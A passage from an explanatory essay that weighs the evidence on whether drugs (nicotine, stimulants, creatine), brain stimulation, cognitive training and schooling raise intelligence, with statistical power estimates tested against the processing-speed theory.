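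The table uses four estimates of that correlation. Two come from studies of reaction time and other simple speed measures, and a third comes from the study in which Schubert and colleagues timed people's brain waves. The fourth is for drift rate. Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, report that drift rate correlates with intelligence at between 0.60 and 0.90. The table uses the lower figure, which requires assuming that nicotine improved drift rate as much as it improved reaction time.

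| Measure of speed | Correlation with intelligence | Predicted gain | Chance of detecting it with 47 people | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of various measures | 0.24 | 0.8 IQ points | 8% | 1,200 |
| Reaction time in three tasks | 0.43 | 1.4 IQ points | 16% | 380 |
| Drift rate | 0.60 | 1.9 IQ points | 27% | 200 |
| Timing of later brain waves | 0.89 | 3.3 IQ points | 65% | 65 |

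The experiment would probably have missed the gain in the first three rows even if the speed theory were true. It would have detected the gain in the last row about two times in three. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence against most versions of the theory.

If nicotine raised scores, the estimated gain of 2.5 points is larger than the theory predicts in the first three rows, and the experiment gives no reason to reject any of the four predictions. If nicotine lowered scores, the confidence interval excludes all four. A supporter of the theory could still argue that nicotine made people faster but also made some of them feel sick or restless, which lowered their scores by more than the extra speed raised them.

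It is also unclear how general the speed-up was. Schubert and Frischkorn point out that the timing of brain waves depends heavily on the task, so researchers have to combine several tasks to measure a stable property of a person. The correlation of 0.89 was based on what three tasks had in common, but the reported effects of nicotine came from a single task. A drug could speed up memory scanning without changing most of the thinking involved in a matrix puzzle.

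Schubert and Frischkorn draw a more cautious conclusion than the original paper. They suggest that the link between speed and intelligence may reflect properties of brain networks that are hard to alter by changing the concentration of neurotransmitters, the chemicals neurons use as signals. They also cite a study in which drift rate, the speed of gathering evidence for a decision, explained almost none of the link between the timing of brain waves and intelligence. This counts against a simple chain in which faster neural processing speeds up evidence gathering, which in turn raises intelligence.

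However, in their own diagram, the structure of a person's brain networks determines the timing of their brain waves and how fast they gather evidence, and these two speeds mediate the link between structure and intelligence. If so, speeding up the relevant processes by any means should raise intelligence, whereas on a strict common-cause account it should not. Their diagram is therefore compatible with the nicotine result only if nicotine sped up the wrong processes, or sped up the right ones too little.

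### What nicotine speeds up

The shorter reaction times could come from speeding up many different parts of a response. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* combines 41 double-blind studies and reports significant benefits of 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations. Fine motor skills improved, so faster reactions may come partly from faster movement. In tests of working memory, response time improved significantly but accuracy did not.

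Inspection time, which does not depend on how fast people move, was shorter after a cigarette containing 0.8 milligrams of nicotine than after sham smoking or no smoking. In a longer session of 480 trials, the advantage over not smoking was significant in the last third, when people are likely to be tired or bored. Nicotine may therefore help people stay alert as well as take in information faster.

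Vangkilde and colleagues measured separately when people start taking in information and how fast they take it in. They gave 24 young non-smokers gum with 2 milligrams of nicotine in one session and placebo gum in another. According to ScienceNordic's *Nicotine worsens processing ability*, letters appeared for a fraction of a second more than 300 times, and participants tried to recall as many as they could, with no pressure to answer quickly.

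With nicotine, people recalled more letters when the display was very short but fewer when it lasted longer. They started taking in letters sooner, but took in only about 55 a second instead of 70. If nicotine gave someone a 5-millisecond head start, at these rates the same person without nicotine would catch up about 18 milliseconds after starting and be ahead from then on.

Nicotine may shorten inspection time by letting people start taking in information earlier, which helps with very brief displays even if they then take it in more slowly. This partial speed-up could also shorten reactions to a single digit without helping with a complicated puzzle, because slower intake matters more when there is a lot to take in.

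Nicotine also made it harder for people to remember red letters while ignoring blue ones. If this happens with other material, it could harm reasoning, since solving a matrix puzzle requires ignoring irrelevant features. According to ScienceNordic, smokers who had gone two hours without a cigarette did about as badly as non-smokers on nicotine. Signe Vangkilde hypothesizes that people do worse when their nicotine level is above or below what their body is used to.

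*Evidence for positive allosteric modulation of cognitive-enhancing effects of nicotine* reports more favourable results. Healthy volunteers watched a rapid stream of digits for particular sequences. With nicotine, they detected more of the sequences and responded faster. Being less careful would have led to more errors, so it cannot alone explain the faster responses. Nicotine may have helped them gather evidence faster or made their attention lapse less often, but the results do not distinguish between these explanations.

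### Higher matrix scores after smoking

Some earlier evidence suggests that nicotine improves reasoning. In *Smoking and raven IQ*, Stough, Mangan and colleagues found that people scored significantly higher on a difficult matrix test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in a session with smoking than in one without. They had predicted this result because nicotine had already shortened reaction times in other experiments.

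There are at least two other explanations. One is that regular smokers may find it hard to concentrate when they go without cigarettes, so smoking would return their scores to normal without raising them further. Grus and Hromatko (2019), in *Acute administration of nicotine does not enhance cognitive functions*, say many earlier studies had this problem because they tested smokers who had not smoked for some time.

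People also know whether they have smoked, and may try harder if they expect smoking to help. *The Influence of Placebo Effect on Craving and Cognitive Performance* describes mixed evidence that expectations affect performance. In one experiment, people who expected a placebo gave more false alarms in an attention test than people who expected nicotine. In another, telling people that nicotine would improve or impair their performance made no difference. Expectations may therefore have affected the matrix scores.

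Grus and Hromatko avoided the withdrawal problem by testing 22 occasional smokers, who smoked less than one cigarette a day. Each person took tests of attention, working memory and mental rotation before and after a cigarette in one session, and before and after a glass of water in another. They became faster with practice in both sessions, but the cigarette made no significant difference to their speed or accuracy.

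This result is compatible with the studies that found benefits. The cigarette contained only 0.5 milligrams of nicotine, and people already got about 96% of the answers right on the attention test, so they had little room to improve. With 22 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was fairly large, at least about 0.6 standard deviations of the individual changes. The study also had no matrix test, so it cannot show whether smoking improves fluid reasoning in people without withdrawal symptoms.

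Nicotine's effect may also depend on who takes it. *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* describes an experiment by Niemegeers and colleagues, who gave younger and older adults a nicotine nasal spray or a placebo. Nicotine had no overall effect in the younger group and made the older group less accurate in tests of working memory and visual memory. In both groups, it helped the people who had done worst and impaired those who had done best.

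Niemegeers and colleagues suggest that people whose brains already work close to their best are easily overstimulated. But chance could produce the same pattern. People who have a bad day during the placebo session will probably do better in the other session whatever they take, and people who have a good day will probably do worse. To rule this out, researchers would need to classify people by their scores in a separate session.

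### Stimulants and the time people spend thinking

People who take prescription stimulants to study often hope to think faster. These drugs include methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), which treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil, which helps people with narcolepsy stay awake. In 2017 Andreas Franke and colleagues published a double-blind trial in which 39 male chess players each took methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine and a placebo on different days. The players played 15-minute games against a computer program adjusted to their strength.

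On each of the three drugs, players spent longer thinking and lost more games because they ran out of time. A player who spends 22.5 seconds on each move can make 40 moves in 15 minutes, but only 36 if they spend 10% longer on each. None of the drugs significantly improved results across all 3,059 games.

The result changed when the researchers left out games lost on time. In the remaining 2,876 games, players did better on methylphenidate and modafinil than on the placebo. This suggests that the extra thinking improved their moves, but leaving out those games may have exaggerated the benefit. Players on the drugs lost more games on time, so the researchers removed more of their defeats. The removed games may also have been unusually difficult, and players would have been more likely to lose them anyway.

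These players did not start thinking faster. If they found better moves, it was most likely because they considered each position for longer. People who score high on untimed matrix puzzles also spend longer on the hard ones, so a drug that makes people more patient might raise scores on such a test. The same drug could lower scores on a test with a strict time limit.

But more effort does not always help. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine (another stimulant) and a placebo in separate sessions. Participants solved knapsack problems, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items that stayed within a weight limit.

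A small example shows why these problems are hard. Suppose a bag holds 10 kilograms, and you can choose from one 6-kilogram item worth $30 and two 5-kilogram items worth $22 each. The 6-kilogram item has the highest value and the highest value per kilogram, but it leaves no room for either of the others. Taking the other two instead gives $44. With a dozen items, a person who keeps swapping them without a good plan can work hard and still miss the best combination.

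People on the drugs spent more time on each problem and moved more items in and out of the bag, but each move added less value on average. They found the best solution about as often as they did on the placebo, roughly half the time, but their solutions were worth less on average. The researchers concluded that the drugs increased motivation but reduced the quality of effort, because people searched more randomly.

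People who scored above average on the placebo tended to score below average on the drugs, and those who scored below average on the placebo tended to score above it on the drugs. Good and bad days alone would normally move both groups toward the average but not past it, so this is stronger evidence of a real difference than the nicotine spray results. However, knapsack problems are only one kind of task, and the trial does not show whether the drugs would have lowered scores on a broad set of intelligence tests.

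People took longer in both the chess and knapsack trials, but the chess players may have chosen better moves, while people in the knapsack trial made worse choices. Chess players have years of practice in what to look for, so extra time may be more useful to them than to people facing an unfamiliar problem. Neither trial tested this explanation directly.

The average benefits of stimulants are small. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined placebo-controlled studies of healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations overall and methylphenidate by 0.21, while dextroamphetamine had no significant effect. Methylphenidate improved recall and sustained attention the most, by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Most of these tests measure memory, attention or self-control, so the gains do not show that stimulants raise g.

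### Creatine

Stimulants mainly change how neurons signal to one another. Creatine is a supplement that helps cells restore their energy supply quickly, so it might let neurons work harder for longer. People get creatine from meat and fish, and their bodies also make some.

In 2003 Caroline Rae and colleagues reported a double-blind trial in which 45 young vegetarians took 5 grams of creatine a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six weeks. They did much better with creatine on a matrix test and on backward digit span (repeating digits in reverse order). The researchers noted that both tasks require speed of processing. The matrix test was timed, so faster work alone might have raised the score. Digit span answers were not timed, but a person who rehearses digits faster could keep more of them in mind.

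In 2023 Julia Sandkühler and colleagues published a larger trial that found much smaller gains. It included 123 people, about half of them vegetarians, who took the same daily dose for the same length of time. The gains equaled about 1 IQ point on the matrix test (p = 0.33) and 2.5 points on backward digit span (p = 0.06). Neither was statistically significant, and vegetarians did not benefit more than people who ate meat.

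The trial gave 123 people both creatine and the placebo, so it had an 80% chance of detecting an average change about a quarter the size of the standard deviation of the individual changes. It should easily have detected an effect as large as the one Rae and colleagues reported. Creatine might still raise scores by a point or two, which would be hard to notice in one person but could matter across a population.

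A 2024 meta-analysis by Chen Xu and colleagues combined 16 creatine trials with 492 participants in total. Creatine improved memory by 0.31 standard deviations and shortened the time people took on tests of processing speed by 0.51. The speed estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.01. Creatine did not significantly improve overall cognitive function. As with nicotine, people may have become faster without a clear gain in general ability, but the trials were too small to rule out a modest gain.

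### Gamma-frequency stimulation during matrix puzzles

In the nicotine experiment, Schubert and colleagues measured speed on a simple memory task and intelligence with separate tests. Emiliano Santarnecchi and colleagues tried instead to speed up reasoning itself. In an experiment published in 2013, they passed a weak alternating current through the scalps of 20 people who were solving matrix puzzles. They applied the current over the left middle frontal gyrus, a region behind the forehead, at 5, 10, 20 or 40 cycles a second. In a sham condition, people wore the electrodes but received no lasting current.

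Electrical stimulation at 40 cycles a second, in the gamma range, helped people find correct answers about 15% faster on puzzles that required them to work out logical rules, but they did not get more puzzles right. Stimulation at the other frequencies did not have this effect, and people did not solve simpler puzzles faster. This makes it unlikely that the current just woke people up or helped them press a key sooner.

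The same group got a similar result in a later experiment, published in 2016. People who were slower to begin with benefited more, and the researchers reported that chance variation between sessions could not explain this difference. Stimulation did not improve performance on a spatial working memory task, so a larger working memory probably does not explain the faster reasoning. An independent group still needs to confirm the result.

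We would expect unchanged accuracy if people took the same steps as before, only sooner. If they had completed more steps before forgetting the early ones, they should have solved more of the hard puzzles. But with 20 people, the 2013 experiment could reliably detect only large changes in accuracy, equivalent to about 6 IQ points or more if scores in different sessions correlate at 0.8. A 15% gain in speed could have produced a smaller improvement that the experiment missed.

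## Training in speed, working memory and reasoning

Nicotine made people faster by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, too little to test most versions of the speed theory. Practice can speed people up much more, at least on some tests. If speed causes intelligence, people who train for weeks to be fast should also reason better.

### Speed games and reasoning games

Allyson Mackey and colleagues compared speed training with reasoning training in *Differential effects of reasoning and speed training in children* (2011). They randomly assigned children aged 7 to 9 at an after-school programme in Oakland, California, to one of two sets of games. Both groups played for an hour twice a week for eight weeks. The reasoning games, such as the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour, required children to consider several rules or steps at once. The speed games, such as Mario Kart and the card game Blink,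 had simple rules and rewarded quick reactions.

*Behavioral and Neural Effects of Reasoning Training* (Mackey, 2012) gives the average scores before and after training. Coding is the timed digit-symbol test. In Cross Out, children mark every copy of a target symbol.

| Test | Reasoning group (17 children) | Speed group (11 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles solved | 15.7 → 20.2 | 17.4 → 19.1 |
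| Coding | 36.5 → 37.8 | 34.3 → 42.6 |
| Cross Out | 14.8 → 16.5 | 15.4 → 18.8 |
| Forward spatial span | 6.0 → 7.1 | 7.0 → 6.6 |
| Backward digit span | 4.1 → 4.5 | 4.1 → 5.2 |

On the matrix test, the reasoning group gained 9.9 IQ points and the speed group 3.5. According to the published abstract, the speed group did not improve on this test, but it had only 11 children, too few to show that. The 95% confidence interval for their gain runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 10. The speed group improved by 1.15 standard deviations on Coding, and speed correlates with intelligence at about 0.24, so the speed theory predicts a gain of about 4 points. The observed gain is close to that, so it is little evidence against the theory. Some of the 3.5 points probably came from taking the test twice, but the study had no untrained group to measure how many.

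The evidence that the reasoning games worked is also weaker than the 9.9 points make it look. The two groups' gains on the matrix test did not differ significantly (p = 0.058 on a one-sided test, about 0.12 on the usual two-sided one). The researchers left out five of the 33 children, three because they were 10 years old and had lost interest, and two because of extreme scores. In the first semester, the testers could work out which group a child belonged to. Children who attended more sessions did not gain more, which is odd if the sessions caused the improvement.

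The reasoning group also improved on spatial span, but the children whose spans grew most were not the ones whose reasoning improved most. A larger working memory therefore probably does not explain the group's higher matrix scores, although a sample of 17 could reveal only a strong link.

### What practice at speed changes

Reinhartz and colleagues used the drift-diffusion model to study practice in 30 young adults, who did 20 training sessions at home over four weeks. In each session, they judged as quickly and accurately as possible whether two faces, two six-digit numbers or two coloured patterns matched. Each person completed about 30,000 trials.

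Drift rate, the speed at which people gathered evidence, rose throughout the training. Caution and non-decision time fell mostly in the early sessions. A short course of speed training may therefore make people faster at gathering evidence, less careful and quicker to respond, while later gains come mainly from faster evidence gathering.

A higher drift rate on a practised task need not mean that thinking has sped up in general. The face pictures showed only 84 people, so participants had many chances to learn the faces. They could not memorise the six-digit numbers, but they could learn to compare them in groups of two or three digits. That skill would raise the drift rate for matching numbers without improving performance on matrix puzzles.

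The gains from training can be narrow in older adults. *Computerized Cognitive Training with Older Adults* (Kueider, Parisi and colleagues, 2012) reviewed several studies of a programme in which people practise finding objects in very brief displays. Four of the studies measured both reaction time and useful field of view, the briefest display in which a person can identify one object and locate another. The table gives the improvements, measured in standard deviations.

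| Study | People | Useful field of view | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards, 2002 | 97 | 1.09 | 0.13 |
| Edwards, 2005 | 126 | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| Roenker, 2003 | 95 | 2.19 | 0.68 |
| Wadley, 2006 | 84 | 1.50 | 0.51 |

On average, people improved by 1.5 standard deviations on the test that resembled their training and by 0.4 on reaction time. If the training had sped up the whole mind, the two gains should have been more alike. Programmes that do not target speed may not improve it at all. *Cognitive Training During Midlife* combined five articles on various kinds of training in middle-aged adults and, after leaving out three outliers, found an effect of 0.01 standard deviations on attention and processing speed.

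A larger trial may show whether a rise in drift rate carries over to reasoning. It compares three speed programmes with simple reaction-time training, as described in its protocol, *Mechanisms of processing speed training and transfer effects across the adult lifespan* (von Bastian, Reinhartz and Udale, 2022). The researchers expected more transfer, meaning improvement on untrained tasks, from programmes that demand more attention control and from larger rises in drift rate. In the UK, Germany and Canada, 476 adults aged 18 to 85 joined the trial and 388 completed it, according to the conference abstract *Effects of attentional control demands in processing speed training* (von Bastian, Reinhartz and Hyde, 2024). The abstract gives no results, so the trial does not yet support or contradict the speed theory.

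### The ACTIVE trial

The largest test of speed training so far is a US trial called Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly (ACTIVE). According to Vargek, Karakatič and Bakračevič (2026), in *Machine Learning Approach for Predicting Older Adults’ Responsiveness to Cognitive Training Interventions*, the trial randomly assigned 2,802 healthy people aged 65 or over to training in speed (702 people), memory (703) or reasoning (699), or to no training (698). The training took ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes within six weeks.

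The speed group searched for objects on a screen as the displays became more complex and appeared for less time. The memory group learned techniques for remembering words and texts. The reasoning group practised finding the rule behind a series, such as a row of letters. The reasoning tests also included series of letters and words, so a gain on them could come from learning how to solve series problems.

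In the first results, published in 2002, Karlene Ball and colleagues reported that each kind of training improved the ability it targeted but not the other two. Five years after training, Sherry Willis and colleagues found that each group still had an advantage in the ability it had trained: 0.76 standard deviations for speed, 0.26 for reasoning and 0.23 for memory. The speed group did no better at reasoning than people who had received no training.

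ACTIVE is better evidence than the Oakland study because its groups were about 60 times as large. If the speed group's general mental speed rose by 1.5 standard deviations, as the useful field of view results would suggest, the speed theory predicts a gain of about 5 IQ points in reasoning, at a correlation of 0.24. A trial of this size would almost certainly detect that. If general speed rose by only 0.4 standard deviations, in line with the gains in reaction time, the predicted gain is 1.4 points. ACTIVE had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, provided reasoning scores before and after training correlated at about 0.8.

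A supporter of the speed theory can still argue that the training improved visual search but had little effect on the steps people use in reasoning. The small gains in reaction time make this plausible. On that view, ACTIVE shows that this kind of speed training does not improve reasoning, but it does not show whether a general increase in mental speed would.

### Speed training and dementia

ACTIVE drew wide attention again in February 2026 because of a result about dementia. Coe (2026) used claims from Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, to identify who was diagnosed with dementia over 20 years. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) reports a 25% lower rate of diagnosis after speed training. Longevity.Technology (2026) adds that the reduction appeared only in people who also completed follow-up "booster" sessions.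 Speed training without boosters made no clear difference, and neither did memory or reasoning training.

The comparison is not fully random. *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors* reports that the trial offered boosters, 11 and 35 months after training, to a random selection of people who had completed at least eight of the ten sessions. People who attend eight sessions may be healthier or more organised than average, and the untrained group included people who would have dropped out. But the trial offered boosters to the memory and reasoning groups under the same rule, and those groups showed no significant reduction. If persistence alone explained the result, they should have benefited too.

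Chance is harder to rule out. With three kinds of training, each with and without boosters, the researchers could compare six groups with the untrained one. If no training had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach significance about a quarter of the time. An earlier ten-year analysis also found fewer cases of dementia after speed training (29% to 48% fewer, according to *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels*), but it followed the same participants, so it is not an independent replication.

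Even if the reduction is real, it does not show that speed training raised anyone's intelligence. A dementia diagnosis depends on how far a person declines and on when a doctor notices. People might cope longer because they see hazards sooner or drive more safely, without reasoning any better. Each kind of training also seems to have helped people in daily life. After ten years, all three trained groups reported fewer difficulties with everyday tasks than the untrained group, according to *Does Dosage Drive Durability?*, though only speed training with boosters was associated with fewer dementia diagnoses.

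### The n-back dispute

If capacity limits reasoning, as supporters of the working memory account believe, training should target capacity rather than speed. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported the first prominent evidence that such training works. About half of the roughly 70 young adults in their study practised dual n-back, a version of the n-back task with two sequences at once (the positions of a square and spoken letters), for 8 to 19 days. As they improved, they had to look back more steps.

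The trained group's scores on matrix tests rose by 0.65 standard deviations and the untrained group's by 0.25, a difference of about 6 IQ points. People who trained for more days gained more. But the control group did nothing between tests, so the trained group's expectation of improving could have contributed to the difference. Faster work could also have contributed, because most participants took a matrix test with a strict time limit.

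In 2013, Thomas Redick and colleagues published an attempt to repeat the result with a better design. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back, a second practised visual search, and a third had no training. The n-back group became much better at n-back but did not gain more than the others on any of a wide range of ability tests, including several of fluid reasoning. Jaeggi (2013) listed many successes but also several failures, and acknowledged that the research was not yet conclusive. More recently, *Limited training and transfer effects in older and young adults* found that 12 sessions of n-back training improved young adults' n-back performance but nothing else.

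The combined results depend on what the control group did. In 2016 Michael Dougherty and colleagues reanalysed the 20 n-back studies behind the average gain of 0.24 standard deviations. The evidence favoured a real gain in fluid reasoning when the control group was untrained, but no gain when it did another activity. A larger meta-analysis that year by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme also found no convincing improvement in non-verbal ability when the control group did some other training.

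Expectations are one possible explanation. Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues tested this in 2016 by recruiting people with two flyers, one that promised cognitive enhancement and one that just advertised a study. After an hour of training, people who had answered the first flyer scored 5 to 10 IQ points higher than before, and the others did not improve. An hour is probably too short to raise anyone's intelligence. However, people chose which flyer to answer, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

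Jaeggi and her co-authors replied that active control groups had not improved more than untrained ones. The training effect was smaller in studies with active controls because the trained groups in those studies improved less. This counts against a simple expectation effect, which should have raised scores in active control groups too. But the original claim is still in doubt, because this doesn't explain why the training did less in the better-controlled studies.

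Such training may also not enlarge working memory at all. De Simoni and von Bastian (2018) distinguish greater capacity from greater efficiency, meaning better use of the capacity a person already has. Someone who learns to remember the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 as the year the Second World War ended needs to hold one item instead of four. This lets them remember more digits, but it doesn't help them keep more parts of a matrix puzzle in mind.

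Some working memory training also trains speed. *Improving fluid intelligence of children through working memory training* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 20 children practised remembering the last three items of a series of unknown length. The task became harder because the items appeared for less time, while the number to remember stayed at three. The children's matrix scores improved more than those of 20 untrained children. The researchers credit better response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action, because children who improved more on it also gained more on the matrix test. The improvement could also come from faster processing, more familiarity with computer tests or the attention the trained children received.

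### Training children to stop

A much larger trial tested response inhibition directly. Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues randomly assigned 235 children aged 6 to 13 to one of two versions of the same computer games (*Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains*, 2024). One group had to stop themselves from responding when a signal appeared, and the other had to respond fast. Both groups averaged about 17 sessions over eight weeks.

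The first group became better at stopping, succeeding 62% of the time after training, up from 56%. Their fluid reasoning scores rose from 114.9 to 121.6, but the speed group's also rose, from 117.7 to 123.0. The data were about six times more likely if the groups improved equally than if they did not. If training improved fluid reasoning by strengthening inhibition, as Wang, Sheng and colleagues suggest, the first group's reasoning should have improved more than the speed group's.

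Because speed training was the control condition, the trial did not test whether speed training works. Both groups gained 5 to 7 points, probably from taking the test twice and growing older between sessions, but confirming that would require an untrained group.

The trial allows a rough check on the speed theory, because the groups' reaction times moved in opposite directions. The inhibition group slowed from 591 to 651 milliseconds and the speed group quickened from 580 to 545, opening a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.24, the speed group should have gained about 3 IQ points more in reasoning than the inhibition group, but it gained 1.4 points less. The uncertainty is about 4.6 points either way, so the predicted difference is at the very edge of what the data allow. This evidence against the theory is weaker because the inhibition group had probably learned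 to wait in case a stop signal came, which delays responses without slowing thought.

Brain scans showed no difference between the groups in the thickness of the cortex or in connections within two networks involved in control. The result was inconclusive for activity in one frontal region that is important for stopping.

Longer training might change the brain more. Mackey scanned 25 adults before and after a course for the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and 24 similar adults who were not studying for it. The course included 70 hours of reasoning practice. Activity in frontal and parietal regions became more closely linked in the trained group, and water moved less freely through some of their white matter, which suggests a physical change in the fibres or the tissue around them. However, people chose whether to take the course, and they took the matrix test only before it. Brain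 structure may therefore change with practice, but the study does not show that the change made anyone more intelligent.

### Whether training has raised g

The most direct evidence that training working memory can raise a general factor comes from mice. In 2010 Kenneth Light and colleagues gave genetically varied mice five different learning tasks and used their overall performance as a measure of general ability. Some mice first trained their working memory by switching between two mazes, keeping track of where they had already been in each. These mice improved at selective attention and did better across the five tasks. The benefit was smaller when the training demanded less selective attention.

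Unlike the experiments on genetically altered mice, this one measured general ability with a range of tasks. Its results suggest that attention mattered more than storage space, which fits process overlap theory. But laboratory mice live in bare cages, so weeks of demanding work may help them more than it would help a person who already goes to school or has a job. General learning ability in mice may also have little in common with human g.

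*Hundred days of cognitive training enhance broad cognitive abilities in adulthood*, by Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger, describes the longest training programme in people. In about 100 daily sessions, 101 younger and 103 older adults practised six tests of perceptual speed, three of working memory and three of memory for events. They improved not only on single tests but also in broad abilities, each estimated from several tests. But the comparison groups did no training, so expectation could explain part of the gains. Everyone who trained also practised both speed and memory, so the study cannot show which of them helped.

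No trial has convincingly shown that training either speed or working memory capacity raises g in people. There is fairly strong evidence against a large effect for the speed training used in ACTIVE and for n-back training when it is compared with active controls. Neither result refutes the theory behind the training, because people mostly got better at the tasks they practised, and it is doubtful that their thinking became faster in general or their working memory larger. Reasoning training has produced the largest single gain, but that gain was measured on one matrix test in 17 children.

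## Schooling and the rise in test scores across generations

Most of the training programmes described so far lasted only weeks or months. Children spend ten years or more at school, so schooling may be a better test of whether intelligence can change. It also tests the speed theory, because schools teach children to read, calculate and reason but do not train them to react quickly.

### The Norwegian reform

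People who stay at school longer score higher on intelligence tests, partly because able pupils are more likely to stay. A law that lengthens compulsory schooling helps to show whether schooling itself raises scores, since it keeps pupils at school whatever their ability. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and municipalities introduced the change in different years. Brinch and Galloway (2012), in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, studied 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958 who had taken the military's ability test at about age 19. They compared the change in scores in municipalities that had just introduced the reform with the change elsewhere.

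The reform raised average IQ by 0.60 points. It raised average schooling by only 0.16 years, because most pupils already stayed for nine years. That works out to 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.5). The researchers found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis as if the reform had come two years earlier or later, so the gain was probably not just a result of scores rising faster in some places for other reasons.

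The reform also introduced a standard curriculum, which could have raised scores even among pupils who would have stayed in school anyway. If the curriculum accounted for 0.2 of the 0.6 points, an extra year of school would raise scores by about 2.5 points. The military test had three timed parts (arithmetic, word similarities and figures), but Brinch and Galloway had only the combined score for most of the men. Their study is good evidence that schooling raises scores, but it cannot show whether the men knew more, reasoned better or worked faster.

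### How much a year of school adds

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's *How much does education improve intelligence?* (2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. The studies used three kinds of comparison, which gave quite different results.

| Who is compared | People | Gain per year of schooling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of schooling | 51,645 | 1.2 IQ points | The earlier test measures ability imperfectly |
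| People affected and unaffected by a change in schooling laws | 456,963 | 2.1 IQ points | The result may apply only to pupils who would have left early |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 IQ points | No study followed the children into adulthood |

The largest estimate partly reflects what schools teach directly. In the comparisons based on cutoff dates, a year of school added 6.2 points on tests of subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests.

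The smallest estimate may still be too high, because earlier tests measure ability imperfectly. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) examines this problem. Two people with the same score at age 11 can differ in ability, because one of them had a good day. The more able one will probably stay at school longer and score higher as an adult, so schooling appears to help more than it does.

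Measurement error in an early test can inflate the estimated effect of schooling on later scores. Most members of the Scottish study of ageing took the same intelligence test at age 11 and again at about 70. Correlations from the study, reported in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015), imply a gain of 1.8 IQ points per year of schooling after controlling for the first score. The estimated gain would fall to 1.3 points if measurement error made up 10% of the variance in the first score, and to 0.7 if it made up 20%.

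Changes in the law avoid this problem, so they provide the best evidence. Genetic evidence gives a similar figure. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* (2020) used genetic variants linked to longer schooling as a natural experiment and estimated a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year. This estimate would be too high if some of the variants also affect intelligence directly.

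Ritchie and Tucker-Drob call education the "most consistent, robust, and durable method" yet found for raising intelligence. Haier's objection that nobody had shown an increase in intelligence is hard to maintain if intelligence means test scores. But most of the studies they analyzed reported scores on single tests, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether schooling raises g.

### Three models of what schooling changes

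Ritchie, Bates and Deary addressed this question with ten tests that members of the Scottish study took at about age 70. They compared three statistical models, each of which controlled for the score at age 11:

- In Model A, schooling raises g, and all the test scores rise through g.
- In Model B, schooling raises g and also directly improves some specific skills.
- In Model C, schooling improves specific skills and does not affect g.

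If Model A were right, schooling should raise scores most on the tests that measure g best, which are roughly those that correlate most with the other tests. The figures in the table are approximate and calculated from the study's correlations. Each gain is uncertain by about 0.8 points either way.

| Test at about age 70 | Average correlation with the other nine tests | Gain per year of schooling, on the IQ scale |
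|---|---|---|
| Recalling a story | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| Matrix puzzles | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| Copying patterns with blocks | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| Digit-symbol coding | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| The general test from age 11 | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| Recalling word pairs | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Symbol search | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| Sorting letters and numbers from memory | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| Repeating digits backwards | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Repeating spatial sequences | 0.33 | 0.4 |

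The size of the gain on a test does not closely follow the test's correlation with g. Sorting letters and numbers from memory is one of the better measures of g, but scores on it rose less than half as much as scores on recalling a story.

Model C fitted best on the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra links. Lower scores are better, and Model A scored 53,515, Model B 53,506 and Model C 53,496. In Model C, schooling had direct links to seven of the ten tests. The researchers could drop the links to the other three, which all measure working memory capacity, without making the fit significantly worse. Measurement error at age 11 does not easily explain Model C's better fit, because it would leave some differences in general ability uncontrolled, and these would make schooling appear to work through g.

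The data show that the gains are uneven across tests, but they cannot prove that g stayed the same. A model in which schooling raises g and also has direct effects, positive or negative, on nine of the ten tests would fit exactly as well as one with direct effects on all ten and no effect on g. In another analysis, which adjusted each test separately for the score at age 11, Model C fit only slightly better than Model B. Schooling might also have raised g in young adults, with the effect fading by age 70.

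### Schooling and speed

In 2013, Ritchie and colleagues used the same Scottish data to ask whether schooling makes people faster. They reported that people with more schooling had higher IQ scores in later life, after controlling for childhood IQ, but that schooling was not significantly related to simple reaction time, choice reaction time or inspection time.

Schooling is unlikely to raise scores by speeding people up. Given a correlation of 0.24 between speed and intelligence, speed would have to improve by about half a standard deviation per year of schooling to raise IQ by 1.8 points. A study of about 1,000 people would almost certainly have detected an improvement that large.

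People with more schooling did score better on another speed test, digit-symbol coding. School gives people years of practice with symbols, written instructions and timed exercises, which could help them on this test without making them react faster to a light.

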